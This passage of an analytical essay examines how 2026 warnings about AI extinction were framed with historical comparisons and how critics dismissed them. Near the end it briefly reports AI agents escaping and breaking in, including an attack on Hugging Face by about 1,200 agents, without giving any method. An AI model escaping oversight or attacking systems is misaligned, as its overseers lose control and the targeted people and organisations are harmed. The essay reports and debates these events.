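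To separate these explanations, researchers would have needed to compare viewers who remembered the war with those who didn't, while accounting for how likely each group thought a new war was. The published summaries of the two main studies report no such comparison. If belief in a present danger was what mattered, adding pictures of Hiroshima to a film about AI wouldn't create that belief.

Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'* reports that Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who appears in the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, presents it as an echo of the 1983 film *The Day After*. Harris stresses that 100 million Americans watched the earlier film at the same time. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right that the controversy affected even people who didn't watch, this shared event may have mattered as much as the film's content. Such an event would be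 hard to repeat with a documentary that people watch separately over several months.

### How commentators dismissed the warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon drew media attention in September 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction followed. Neither warning relied on a comparison to a historical atrocity, and commentators rejected them for many other reasons.

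Some questioned the motive. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that insiders who say their products could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. This fits an executive raising money better than an employee who has just resigned. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has promoted a myth of geniuses creating technology beyond ordinary comprehension, and now seems to believe it. If so, Coxon could be sincere and still be repeating the industry's story.

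Others questioned the speakers' expertise. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. A campaigner who replaces a Hiroshima comparison with a list of expert signatories would still have to answer this objection.

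Critics also made historical comparisons. The headline of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, presents the pandemic as a lesson in overreaction, and the subheading reads "rushed regulation is bad regulation". Lind argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with AI, and cites President Trump and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, in support. But in the post he quotes, Khan also calls for new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws, so she agrees with him less than he suggests.

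Others had used Covid against AI warnings before that autumn. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* lists the pandemic among the threats that experts managed badly. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* places AI in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including forecasts of mass famine in the 1960s. It cites a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and puts Covid's toll at 7 million. The example is poor because 7 million counts only the deaths that countries officially reported. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

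Neither a list of ignored warnings that came true nor a list of failed warnings proves much about the next one. But the Covid comparison creates a practical problem for campaigners. The 2023 extinction statement ranked AI alongside pandemics because the signatories expected readers to agree that governments should take pandemics seriously. A reader who mainly remembers lockdowns and school closures may draw the opposite lesson, so even a catastrophe comparison that accuses nobody can backfire.

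Writers also compared warnings about AI to religion, as Stock (2026) did in the headline *The cult of AI armageddon*. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls that King Æthelred of England responded to a Viking army in 1009 with three days of national prayer, and that in 1014 the Archbishop of York preached that the world was nearing its end. The world survived, but the Vikings were a real threat, and they burned Oxford and drove Æthelred into exile. Someone who wants AI safeguards could use the same story to argue that a real threat needs a better defence than prayer.

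*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, takes its title from Tom Lehrer's 1959 comic song about nuclear war. Pinker quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and follows the quotation with Lehrer's cheerful line about everyone dying together. His comparison with nuclear war makes the AI warning sound ridiculous rather than serious.

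These critics attacked the warning itself or the people who gave it. Welby's critics, however, could agree with him about climate change and still object to his mentioning the Nazis. Leaving out atrocity analogies would therefore have denied Coxon's and Hubinger's critics one more objection, but would not have protected either of them from dismissal.

### How others defended alarm

The strongest defences relied on what AI systems had just done. Futrelle bases his argument on the summer's escapes and break-ins, including the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 1,200 agents. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A critic can dispute that personal judgment by examining what the agents did, without having to decide whether the engineers resemble Nazis.

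Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, argues that alarm about AI is justified but that the extinction debate is largely beside the point. Marcetic says that military reliance on an AI tool contributed to an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls, and that AI targeting was central to Israel's destruction of Gaza. He also describes an AI-generated report containing the false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the error after American aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship.

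Marcetic uses the word "atrocity" for killings in which he says AI played a part, so he is offering evidence rather than an analogy. Readers can dispute how much the software contributed, a question that doesn't arise when AI is compared to Hiroshima. The evidence supports restricting AI's use in choosing targets and making people check its reports, but it doesn't show that a future system could escape human control.
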